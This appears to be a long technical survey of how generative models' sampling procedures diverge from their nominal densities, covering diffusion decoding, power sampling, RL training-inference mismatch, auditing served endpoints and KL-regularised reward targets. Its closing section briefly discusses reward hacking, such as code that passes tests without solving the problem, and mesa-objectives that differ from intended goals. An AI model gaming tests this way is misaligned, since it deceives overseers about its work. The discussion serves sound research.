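*ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a city that is equally likely to be "New York" or "Mexico City". The first word is then "New" or "Mexico", and the second "York" or "City", each with probability one half. A sampler that draws both words at once ignores the connection between them, so half its outputs are "New City" or "Mexico York", even though its prediction for each word is correct.

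Kang and colleagues proved a lower limit on this error. The KL divergence from the data to the outputs is at least the total correlation of the tokens filled together, which measures how far their joint distribution is from independence. For the two cities, the total correlation is one bit. *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) separates the error of a step into a part from the network's predictions for individual tokens, which better training can reduce, and a part from the dependence between the tokens, which can shrink only if the sampler chooses different tokens to fill together.

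The loss can be severe in simple tasks. An ideal model asked to put ten items into a random order always succeeds if it fills one position at a time. It succeeds 25% of the time if it fills two positions per step, and 0.04% of the time if it fills all ten at once, because positions filled in the same step can receive the same item. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA 1.5, a masked diffusion language model, on tasks of this kind, and its accuracy followed their formulas.

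A common remedy is to fill only the positions where the network is confident. This works for the random order, because no item has a probability above one half until only one position remains. It can fail when the task is to replace one randomly chosen item in a list of ten. Each position should keep its item with 90% probability, so a sampler that has an 80% threshold and always picks the most likely token fills every position at once and replaces nothing.

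Kang and colleagues note that recent masked diffusion models can match left-to-right models in quality, so these results do not show that masked diffusion models write poor text in general. But a score obtained at one token per step does not apply to a faster setting of the same model.

### Models trained for a few steps

Developers can also speed up generation through distillation, which trains a second network, the student, to do in a few steps what the original model, the teacher, does in many. The student then depends on the schedule of steps it was trained with. *Learning Few-Step Diffusion Models by Trajectory Distribution Matching* (2025) reports that a generator trained for a given number of steps gives worse results with fewer. Several earlier methods have the same limitation because they train each step towards targets at predetermined noise levels. The paper's remedy is to train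 the generator for several step counts and give it the chosen count as an input.

Distilled models resemble short-run energy models more than ordinary diffusion models do, because training fits their parameters to a particular sampling protocol. The likelihood under the teacher's flow does not describe what the student produces.

One common difference is a loss of variety. *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) describes how few-step students can produce nearly the same image for a given prompt, whatever the starting noise. Such a student may still produce realistic images across different prompts, so a test with one image per prompt could miss the problem.

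Much of the loss seems to occur in the first step. *Distilling Diversity and Control in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that using the original model for that step alone restored substantial diversity. *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation* (2026) repeated the test on a four-step student of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. It replaced the student's first step with teacher steps covering the same range of noise and left the other three unchanged. A diversity score based on image features rose from 0.214 to 0.312 and increased for 98 of 100 prompts. The first step accounted for 91% of the gain, and replacing later steps as well added little.

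## Do language models have a gap between probabilities and outputs?

A language model that generates text from left to right has no gap if each token is sampled directly from its next-token probabilities. Gaps appear when a user changes the decoding rule (the way of choosing tokens), when two programs run the same weights differently, or when a provider serves an altered model. Most of these changes affect only the outputs, but reinforcement learning trains the model on its outputs, so a gap there can also bias the parameters.

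### Exact sampling, one token at a time

The model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(text) = p(first token) × p(second token, given the first) × p(third token, given the first two) × ...

Each factor has its own normalising sum, which covers only the vocabulary. The vocabulary of Llama 3, Meta's open-weight model, has 128,256 tokens, so a computer can calculate each sum exactly. An energy-based model instead requires a single sum over all possible outputs.

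Ancestral sampling draws the first token from the first factor, the second from the second, and so on until it draws a token that marks the end. The finished texts follow the nominal density exactly, apart from numerical error. There is no Markov chain, and so no mixing time. (Masked diffusion models lose this exactness when they fill several positions at once.)

### Why low temperature does not sharpen whole texts

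Users often lower the temperature to favour likely tokens. At temperature τ, the sampler raises each next-token probability to the power α = 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

It is tempting to think that this also raises the probability of each whole text to the power α. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a common misconception and prove that it is wrong. Their example has two tokens, a and b, and texts of length two. The table shows it for α = 2, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one:

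| Text | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1/2, token by token | Whole-text probability squared and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 0.444 | 0.390 | 0.561 |
| ba | 0.278 | 0.305 | 0.219 |
| bb | 0.278 | 0.305 | 0.219 |

Lowering the temperature makes the most probable text, ab, less common. The first token is b with probability 0.556, so a low temperature favours b. But the two texts that start with b divide the 0.556 between them, and each is less probable than ab.

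The last column is the power distribution, which is proportional to p(text)^α. To draw its first token correctly, a sampler has to multiply each token's low-temperature weight by the sum of its continuations' probabilities, each raised to the power α. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) credits this result to Ji and colleagues. The sum is 1 for *a*, which has only one continuation, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for *b*. The weights are then 0.444² × 1 = 0.198 for *a* and 0.556² × 0.5 = 0.154 for *b*. Normalizing them gives *a* a probability of 0.561.

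For a text of several hundred tokens, this factor is a sum over every possible continuation, and nobody can calculate it. The power distribution is an energy-based model with energy −α log p(text) and the usual intractable normalising constant.

### A Markov chain that rewrites text

Karan and Du sample from the power distribution approximately with α = 4. They use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, an MCMC method that proposes a change and then accepts or rejects it:

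1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, using the model at temperature 1/4.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and rewrite everything from there on.
3. Accept or reject the rewrite. The acceptance probability depends on the probabilities of the two versions under the power distribution and on how likely the procedure was to propose each from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been ten proposals, then return to step 1.

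The number of proposals is fixed, so the output distribution generally lies between the starting distribution and the target. In the two-token example with α = 2, suppose each proposal rewrites the whole text at temperature 1/2. The sampler accepts every move from ba or bb to ab, and half of the moves in the other direction. The share of ab is 0.39 at the start, 0.51 after one proposal, 0.55 after two and 0.56 after three. A text with hundreds of tokens has far more states, and Karan and Du acknowledge that the mixing time of such a chain can be exponentially long.

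They compared the sampler with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, which they applied to the same models using mathematics problems. The benchmarks are MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA (science questions). The figures for two of their three models, in percent correct, are:

| Model | Benchmark | Base model | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
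| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

The first three columns of figures use the same parameters, so a benchmark score depends on both the model and its decoding rule. Across all three models, low temperature alone accounts for about two thirds of the gain from power sampling on these benchmarks. Power sampling's advantage over GRPO in programming is less impressive than it looks, because the GRPO models were trained only on mathematics. Power sampling also generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

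Accuracy levelled off at about ten proposals per block. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a variant of the method and found that going from 10 to 12 proposals changed its accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on three models. This shows that ten proposals are enough for the benchmark, but the chain may still not have reached the power distribution.

The sampler probably has not converged to the power distribution. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) examined three samplers with this target and found them largely insensitive to α. The paper attributes their gains to a search for high-probability text, not to convergence. One of the three was *Power-SMC* (2026), which generates text token by token without a Markov chain. It matched or beat Karan and Du's method in 13 of 16 comparisons and ran 7 to 40 times faster. If both samplers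 reached the power distribution, their similar accuracy would be good evidence that the distribution accounts for the gains, but both could also benefit simply from favouring probable text.

The gains also vary with the task. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) used the same α and number of proposals with Qwen3-4B-Base on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, the chain scored 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 and 13.3% for always taking the most likely token. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling and below the 11.1% for always taking the most likely token. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

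### Decoding rules that leave tokens out

Many decoding rules remove unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. Greedy decoding keeps only the most probable token.

If nucleus sampling removes 2% of the probability at every step, about 87% of the 100-token texts that ancestral sampling would produce contain at least one token that nucleus sampling would exclude. The truncated sampler can't produce any of these texts, so a likelihood calculated from the full probabilities does not describe that sampler.

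Truncation can also produce texts that have probability zero under the model. Suppose the end token has probability 0.1 at every step and two ordinary tokens have 0.45 each. Ancestral sampling stops after ten tokens on average. Top-2 sampling never stops, because the end token always ranks third. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.8 never stops either, because the two ordinary tokens already total 0.9. Both truncation methods therefore produce only endless texts, which have a total probability of zero under the model.

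In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved that top-k sampling, nucleus sampling, greedy decoding and beam search (which keeps several partial texts at once) can produce endless text from a model whose own distribution contains only finite texts. To prove this, they constructed a neural network that always ranks the end token last. The theorem doesn't show that trained models behave this way, but in experiments with models trained on Wikipedia text, these methods produced sequences far longer than any in the training data.

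Welleck and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to keep the end token among the candidates at every step, whatever its rank. The other is to build the model so that the probability of ending rises with every token, which also makes greedy decoding stop. Most systems impose a maximum length, which cuts off an endless text but does not make the text before the cut more probable.

### One set of weights, two programs

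Reinforcement learning brings the gap into training. The model writes answers, a reward scores them, and an update makes well-rewarded answers more probable. If π is the model's distribution over answers, the average update should be proportional to

average of [reward × ∂ log π(answer)/∂θ] over answers drawn from π

In most large systems, one program generates the answers and another calculates the derivatives. The inference program, such as vLLM, is built for fast generation, while the training program, such as FSDP, has to compute gradients. Both load the same weights, but they can give the same token different probabilities. With μ for the inference program's distribution, the update actually follows

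average of [reward × ∂ log π(answer)/∂θ] over answers drawn from μ

The inference and training programs differ because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit number format, where (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 = 3 but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) = 2. The format cannot represent 2.5 and rounds it to 2. Inference programs produce one token at a time, while training programs process a whole text in parallel, so they add the same numbers in different orders. They may also use different code for the same operation.

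Rounding can have a larger effect in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. A tiny numerical difference can change which experts the model selects, and so change the result substantially. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found small disagreements, consistent with rounding, in a model without experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, most disagreements were also small, but a few were extreme. After reinforcement learning, the ratio of the two programs' probabilities for a token averaged about 7, and its square averaged 9.2 million.

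The two programs' probabilities can also differ greatly for models without experts. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that, for some tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, lecture slides by Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), reports a largest difference of about 0.4 for a half-billion-parameter model. The largest difference tended to grow with the length of the answer and with how differently the two programs divided the work among processors.

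Typical differences are much smaller, but they accumulate. If the log-probabilities of 8,000 tokens each differ by about 0.01 in a random direction, the log-probability of the whole answer differs by about 0.9, so its probability differs by a factor of about 2.4.

### How the mismatch biases learning

This is the closest parallel to contrastive divergence (CD) among language models. The likelihood gradient requires samples from the nominal density, but CD uses samples taken after n steps. Similarly, reinforcement learning with two programs uses samples from μ, although the gradient requires samples from π. In both cases, the average update can be nonzero at parameters where the true gradient is zero.

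Marek and Ryabinin demonstrate this by giving every answer a reward of 1. No answer is better than any other, so there is nothing to learn. The average update is zero if the samples come from π, but generally not if they come from μ.

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens, and a single parameter θ sets the log-odds of the first. Let the first token have probability p in the training program and q in the inference program. The derivative of the log-probability is 1 − p when the sampler draws the first token and −p when it draws the second, so the average update is proportional to

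q × (1 − p) − (1 − q) × p = q − p

Like the CD update, this is a difference between two averages. If p is 0.50 and q is 0.51, the update raises θ slightly, and the system copies the new θ to the inference program. If that program always adds 0.04 to the log-odds, q is again larger than p and the next update also raises θ. With a learning rate of 1, p passes 0.9 after about 335 updates, even though the reward never favoured either token.

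Here the sampler changes with the model, so the error feeds back into itself and the process has no finite stopping point. A fixed sampler would do less harm, because learning would stop when p reached q. CD normally does stop, at slightly wrong parameters.

Marek and Ryabinin call this part of the update drift. The rest, the signal, depends on which tokens lead to higher rewards. Developers usually subtract the average reward of several answers to the same prompt, which would remove the drift in this example because every reward would become zero. In general, subtracting the average only reduces the drift. When an answer starts well, its expected reward is above the average for the prompt, so the updates still pull the model towards the inference program's probabilities at that point.

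*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) shows that the bias of a single update is at most proportional to the total variation distance between the two programs' answers, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of answers. A small distance therefore guarantees a small bias in one update, but the result doesn't cover how bias accumulates over a whole training run.

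### A control run without mismatch

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the effect by building an inference program whose token probabilities match the training program's exactly. The paper trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with this program and with vLLM, keeping everything else the same. With vLLM, performance began to decline after 280 updates, and the score on validation problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the exact program, the score reached 0.534. This is strong evidence that numerical disagreement between the training and inference programs can ruin a training run on its own.

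Another test in the paper checked whether updates moved token probabilities in the intended direction, as measured in the program that generates the answers. During the first ten updates of a smaller model, the probabilities of 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way with vLLM, and none did with the exact program.

Ordinary monitoring can miss a disagreement between the training and inference programs. In one run of the smaller model, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 updates, but a standard measure of how far each update moves the model stayed close to its value in the control run. The training program supplied both sets of probabilities for this measure, so it could not detect the disagreement.

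Some mismatches have less severe effects. When Marek and Ryabinin used a mildly compressed sampler, uncorrected training stayed stable for 800 updates and did about as well as the corrected methods. Yao and colleagues suggest that the mismatch may be negligible on simple tasks.

### Reducing the mismatch

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to the number format in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*. Most developers use BF16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008. FP16 uses the same amount of memory but covers a narrower range more finely, so its next number above 1 is about 1.001. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller.

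Qi and colleagues tested the formats on 1,460 problems that the model could already solve in 20% to 80% of attempts, so a good training method should eventually solve nearly all of them. With BF16, standard GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. With FP16, training reached about 99%. Running an existing model in different formats without further training hardly changed its scores, so in these experiments the format mattered mainly because training kept amplifying the rounding errors.

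A second approach keeps the two programs and reweights each answer by π(answer)/μ(answer). This reweighting, called importance sampling, removes the bias on average. But the ratio can be very large for a few answers, which makes the updates very noisy. Most methods therefore correct each token separately or cap the ratio, which brings back some bias.

Marek and Ryabinin instead subtract the drift directly, which is possible because the average derivative under μ is a sum over the vocabulary at each step. Their correction needs no ratios, but it still measures the relation between tokens and rewards on the inference program's samples, so the update differs from the one that exact sampling would give.

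Large systems also generate answers while training continues, so some answers come from outdated weights. This lag would remain even if the two programs agreed exactly. It resembles the lag in persistent contrastive divergence, whose chains fall behind the current parameters.

Correcting the gradient leaves one problem, which Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap. Training improves π, but users receive answers from μ, and the best parameters for π may not be the best for μ. In their experiments, the most stable corrected method with BF16 reached 95% on the training problems and 34% on AIME 2024, compared with 99% and 39% with FP16. They attribute this difference partly to the deployment gap, although the corrected method also learned more slowly because its updates were noisier.

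### Testing a served model

Most people use large models through a provider's interface and see only the text it returns. The provider may compress the weights, fine-tune them, add a watermark or apply a different decoding rule. Common benchmark checks use greedy decoding and short answers, so they can miss changes in the distribution users sample from.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) tested 31 commercial endpoints, each offering one of four Llama models, from nine providers. They compared the outputs with samples from Meta's published weights and concluded that 11 endpoints served a different distribution. The 11 were all four of Perplexity's endpoints, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's and one each from Fireworks and Replicate.

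Their test draws about ten completions per prompt from each source. It scores the similarity of two completions by counting the positions where they have the same character, and then calculates

(average similarity within the reference samples) + (average similarity within the endpoint's samples) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

The calculated value is close to zero if both sources have the same distribution. Repeating the calculation on pairs of reference samples shows how large the value can get by chance. Gao and colleagues accepted an endpoint if it matched the weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Testing one endpoint on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

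Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The outputs from Perplexity's version seemed less varied than the reference samples, although Gao and colleagues had requested temperature 1. The test doesn't show whether changed weights or a changed decoding rule caused the difference.

Passing the test does not prove that the two distributions are the same. In simulations that compared tokens instead of characters, the test detected changes such as compression and watermarking with a median probability of 77%, but it was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit precision. All of Together.ai's endpoints passed, although the company disclosed that it compressed its models. (Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai, as disclosed in the paper.) The results date from summer 2024 and don't describe what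 these providers serve now.

A later paper, *API-TAIL* (2026), tries to separate acceptable changes to a model's output distribution from unacceptable ones. Honest providers use different temperatures, truncation rules and hidden instructions, all of which change the distribution. A dishonest provider might use a cheaper model for only some requests. The method scores how surprising each response is under the claimed model, adjusted for temperature. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, while a substitute model produces individual responses that stay unusual at every temperature.

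Text alone reveals some settings better than others. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) could clearly detect a temperature of zero from the returned text, but could not distinguish nearby temperatures. It could detect reduced precision for some models and prompts but not others.

A cooperating provider can offer stronger evidence by proving cryptographically that it ran the promised computation. Gao and colleagues considered such proofs impractical for large language models, citing a system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction of a small image classifier. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by checking only a small, selected fraction of requests. In its experiments, this slowed the service by less than 1% and reliably distinguished honest from dishonest execution.

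## Should an audit examine the density, the procedure or the objective?

An audit should examine whatever its claim is about. It should test the sampling procedure if the claim is about the outputs users receive, and the density if the claim is about the scores the model assigns. The training objective shows what the developers were aiming for, but it is weak evidence of what the model learned.

### The argument and its premises

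The argument for this answer has three premises:

1. An audit tests a claim about a trained system.
2. Such claims concern different things: the outputs that users receive, the scores that the model assigns, or what the developers meant training to achieve.
3. Evidence about one of these things supports a claim about another only if someone has shown how they are connected.

If these premises hold, the auditor should start from the claim and test either what it is about or something with a known connection to that.

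Some audits seem to begin without a claim, because the auditor is looking for anything that might be wrong. Their results are still claims, for instance that a team with access to the weights searched for three days and found no hidden objective. Nobody can judge such a claim without knowing what the team examined.

The density and the sampling procedure sometimes define the same distribution. When a language model generates text at temperature 1 with no truncation, its outputs follow its probabilities, so a test of either covers both. The distinction matters when the sampler departs from the density, as it does with short Markov chains, guided diffusion and low-temperature decoding.

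The demand for a demonstrated connection is easier to dispute, since good likelihoods and good samples often go together. Theis and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Gerhard and colleagues in which models with higher likelihoods also produced samples that fooled people more often. But the images were small patches, and every model had been trained towards high likelihood. Theis and colleagues warn that the correlation may disappear in models with other training objectives, so it demonstrates a connection only for the kinds of model in which someone has observed it.

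A mathematical bound can also connect the model's density to what users receive. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.98 removes at most 2% of the probability at each step, so it can raise the probability of a 100-token text by a factor of at most 0.98^(−100), or about 7.5. If the model gives all harmful texts of that length a total probability of one in a million, users will receive one at most about 7.5 times in a million. With a threshold of 0.9, the factor is about 38,000 and the limit rises to almost 4%, so the same evidence about the density provides little assurance.

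### When the claim concerns outputs

The main reason to audit the procedure is that most users of a generator see only its outputs. Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *EBM Life Cycle*, trained separate energy-based image models for different uses, each with its own sampling protocol. For image generation, a second network proposed a starting image and a Langevin run improved it, with the best results at around 250 steps. For protecting a classifier from adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image that cause a wrong answer), the run started at the attacked image and lasted about 2,000 steps, long enough to remove the attacker's changes but not the object in the picture.

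Both kinds of model produced defective images when the chains ran well beyond the intended length. Users of the image generator never run it for that long, so these defects are no reason to reject it. But good images are not enough to justify trusting it as a defence, since Hill and colleagues report that models with high-quality short-run images are not stable enough over the longer runs that defence requires.

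### When the claim concerns scores

Some applications use only the density. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025), by the CMS Collaboration, which runs one of the detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, describes a model for detecting unusual sprays of particles. Its energy is the error an autoencoder makes in compressing and reconstructing a spray's measurements, and a high energy marks the spray as a possible sign of new physics. The Markov chain runs only during training, so a test of its outputs would examine something the physicists never use.

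A model can produce good short-run samples even when its energy is unreliable as an anomaly score. In the Gaussian model from the section on short runs, training with runs of length 0.4 gave the right sampled variance but a negative J, so the energy, Jx²/2, falls as x moves away from the data. An anomaly score based on this energy would rank x = 10 as less anomalous than x = 0.

A valid density can also give misleading scores. In the three-dimensional version of that model, the nominal variance along the widest direction of the data was 9.3 instead of 1.8. A point three standard deviations out along that direction should have an energy of 4.5, but the model gives it 0.87. A point two standard deviations out along the narrowest direction gets 1.96, close to the correct value of 2. The model therefore ranks the first point as less unusual than the second, when it should be ranked as more unusual.

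Combining models also depends on the density. Adding two energy functions multiplies their densities, which favours outputs that are probable under both models. For example, two copies of the Gaussian model trained for a time of 0.6 each have J = 0.314 and a sampled variance of 1. The product of two Gaussians with variance 1 has variance 0.5, but the summed energy has a nominal variance of 1.59, and a short run of the original length gives 0.84. Each model passes a test of its own samples, but the combination has the wrong variance in both its nominal density and its short-run samples. Comparing models by likelihood has the same weakness, because the likelihood describes the nominal density and not the short run.

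Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, tested energy as an anomaly score on photographs. An image classifier gives each class a number, called a logit, and they defined the energy of an image as

E(x) = −log(sum over classes of exp(logit))

They trained the network on CIFAR-10 both to classify images and to model them, using persistent chains with 20 Langevin steps per update. A correct sampler with their step size would have added noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 at each step, but they used 0.01. They then tested how well several scores separated CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones. Each figure below is the probability that the score ranks a CIFAR-10 image as more familiar than an unfamiliar one, so guessing would give 0.5.

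| Score | House numbers | Blends of CIFAR-10 images | CIFAR-100 photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density of Glow, a separate model | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Energy | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Size of the energy's gradient | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Highest class probability | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Highest class probability, ordinary classifier | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.62 |

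The energy did better than chance on all four collections, but worse than two other scores from the same network. On images of a single colour, it scored 0.51. The energy also partly reflected the subject of the picture, since the 100 generated images with the lowest energy were all of cars.

A generative model's density may fail to detect anomalies even when it is easy to calculate and the model's samples follow it exactly. Glow has both properties because it turns noise into images with an invertible network, yet it assigned higher density to house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs 95% of the time. A claim that a density detects anomalies therefore needs a test on anomalies, and the result applies only to anomalies like those in the test.

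### Settings that change after the audit

One objection to auditing the procedure is that testing a single protocol is too narrow, because a provider can change the temperature or the number of steps the day after the audit. Grathwohl and colleagues saw an extreme case during training, when young chains almost always showed frogs and old chains almost always showed cars. An auditor who sampled only young chains would have concluded that the model could generate only frogs.

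The auditor can respond by testing a stated range of settings and limiting the claim to that range. Suppose an auditor draws 300 outputs, choosing the settings at random each time, and finds no failures. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the failure rate, averaged over the range, is below 1%. But if one combination of settings has a 0.5% chance of being drawn each time and always fails, the auditor has a 22% chance of missing it. The auditor therefore also needs to run separate tests of the settings most likely to cause failures.

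Under this reply, the audit lapses when the provider leaves the tested range, so someone has to check whether that has happened. The reply also works less well for models with published weights, because their users can choose settings that no auditor considered. The claim extends to those settings only through a connection like the limit for nucleus sampling.

### The density that reward training aims for

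Developers usually fine-tune language models with a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that maximising the average reward alone has an unwelcome solution. If one answer has the highest reward, the best possible model produces only that answer. Developers therefore often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, the one they started from:

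objective = average reward − β × KL(trained model‖base model)

This objective has an exact optimum, and Korbak and colleagues show that it is

target(x) = base(x) × exp(reward(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the normalising constant. To see why, take the log of the target and substitute it into KL(q‖target) for any model q. Rearranging gives

average reward under q − β × KL(q‖base) = β × (log Z − KL(q‖target))

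The left side is the objective. The right side is largest when the divergence from the target is zero, so maximising the objective brings the model as close to the target as possible. The target is an energy-based model with energy −log base(x) − reward(x)/β, and for long texts its normalising constant Z is usually intractable.

Suppose the base model answers a question correctly 10% of the time and exp(1/β) = 81, so β is about 0.23. The target multiplies the weight of correct answers by 81, from 0.1 to 8.1, while the weight of wrong answers stays at 0.9, so the target is correct 90% of the time. If the base model were correct half the time, the same β would give a target that is correct 98.8% of the time. An auditor therefore can't tell from β alone what the developers were aiming for.

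Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing the target from approximating it. The target may not reflect what people want, or the trained model may approximate a good target poorly. An audit of the objective can address only the choice of target.

### Why the trained model can miss the target

The target may lie outside what the network can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows this with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. A sequence earns a reward of 1 if its first and last tokens match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The trained model chooses each token based only on the previous one, so it cannot reliably match the last token to the first while letting the middle one vary.

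As β shrinks, the target approaches the base model restricted to valid sequences, with their relative probabilities unchanged. This restricted model gives about 49% of its probability to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.2, the trained model put 97% on those three, which it can produce by repeating a token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. The trained model would score nearly full marks on a test of correctness, even though it rarely produces most of the valid sequences.

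Dymetman found that a model able to represent the restricted base model could collapse in the same way at small β, because gradient training started in the wrong direction and did not recover. Training may also stop before it reaches the target. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the model matches the target only as training converges, and that in practice a KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping early.

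The program may also compute the wrong update. The exact KL penalty is a sum over all possible answers, so programs estimate it from the answers they sample. If r is the base model's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained model's, two common estimates are −log r, known as K1, and r − 1 − log r, known as K3. Both are correct on average, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that their gradients can still be wrong, depending on whether the program subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss it differentiates.

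Adding the estimate to the loss leaves out how a change in the parameters alters which answers the model samples. Hinton left out a similar term when he derived contrastive divergence, and here too the omission can move the resting point. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, the base model gives each a probability of one half, and β is 0.5. The target gives the right answer a probability of 0.881. If the rest of the update is exact, training from the base model leads to these results:

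| Estimate and placement | Final probability of the right answer | Training in Shah and colleagues' experiments |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.881 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Rises towards 1 | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Rises towards 1 | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | 0.809 | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, the penalty's average gradient is zero, so there is effectively no penalty. GRPO popularized putting K3 in the loss, which in this example settles on a different model from the target. The difference grows as β shrinks. At β = 0.1, the target gives the wrong answer about once in 22,000 tries, while the model trained with K3 in the loss gives it about once in 21 tries.

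Shah and colleagues trained language models with seven and eight billion parameters on mathematics problems. The models trained with K1 in the reward, the only one of the four options with an unbiased gradient, did better on both mathematics and other subjects. Training was also stable with K3 in the loss, whose gradient is biased, so stable training does not show that the gradient is correct.

For rewards of 0 and 1, an auditor can measure the distance from the target, because Z depends only on how often the base model is correct. In the example with exp(1/β) = 81, Z = 0.9 + 8.1 = 9. Suppose the trained model is correct 90% of the time, just like the target, but its KL divergence from the base model is 3. Then

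KL(trained model‖target) = log 9 − 0.9 × log 81 + 3 = 2.20 − 3.96 + 3 = 1.24

The trained model has the intended success rate but the wrong distribution over answers. This test needs the base model, the reward and the trained model's probabilities, so only the developer or someone with similar access can run it.

### What a training objective leaves open

A model can do well on its training objective without having learned the goal its developers intended. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained model need not even have reward as its goal. The essay is about methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, in which the reward sets the direction and size of each parameter update. Reward reinforces whatever computation produced the rewarded behaviour, whether or not that computation was directed at obtaining reward.

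Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser only if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would rather get the reward and no pizza than eat the pizza and get no reward.

Critics reply that this covers too few systems. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, an agent that predicts the reward of each plan and picks the plan with the highest prediction is designed to aim at reward. Critics also point to reward hacking, where a language model earns reward without doing the task, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem.

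Reward hacking shows that a model learned something other than the intended task, but not that its goal is reward, because it could have learned to make tests pass. These two goals would lead to different behaviour only when passing the tests brings no reward. Turner's definition suggests testing such cases, so experiments can partly settle the dispute over any one model.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) considers networks that themselves search for outputs that score well by some internal criterion. It calls this criterion the mesa-objective and the developers' criterion the base objective. Training selects a network because it does well on the base objective, but after training the network's outputs no longer depend on that objective.

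Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent would earn the same reward in every training maze whether its goal was to reach a door or to reach something red, so training on these mazes cannot distinguish the two goals. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, an agent that had learned the second goal would competently navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

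Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge the main limits of their argument. A trained network may not perform any search, in which case it has no mesa-objective. They also say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to pursue a coherent goal. These doubts weaken predictions about networks with goals of their own, but the problem with the doors remains, because a network that had only learned a habit of approaching red things would fail in the same maze.

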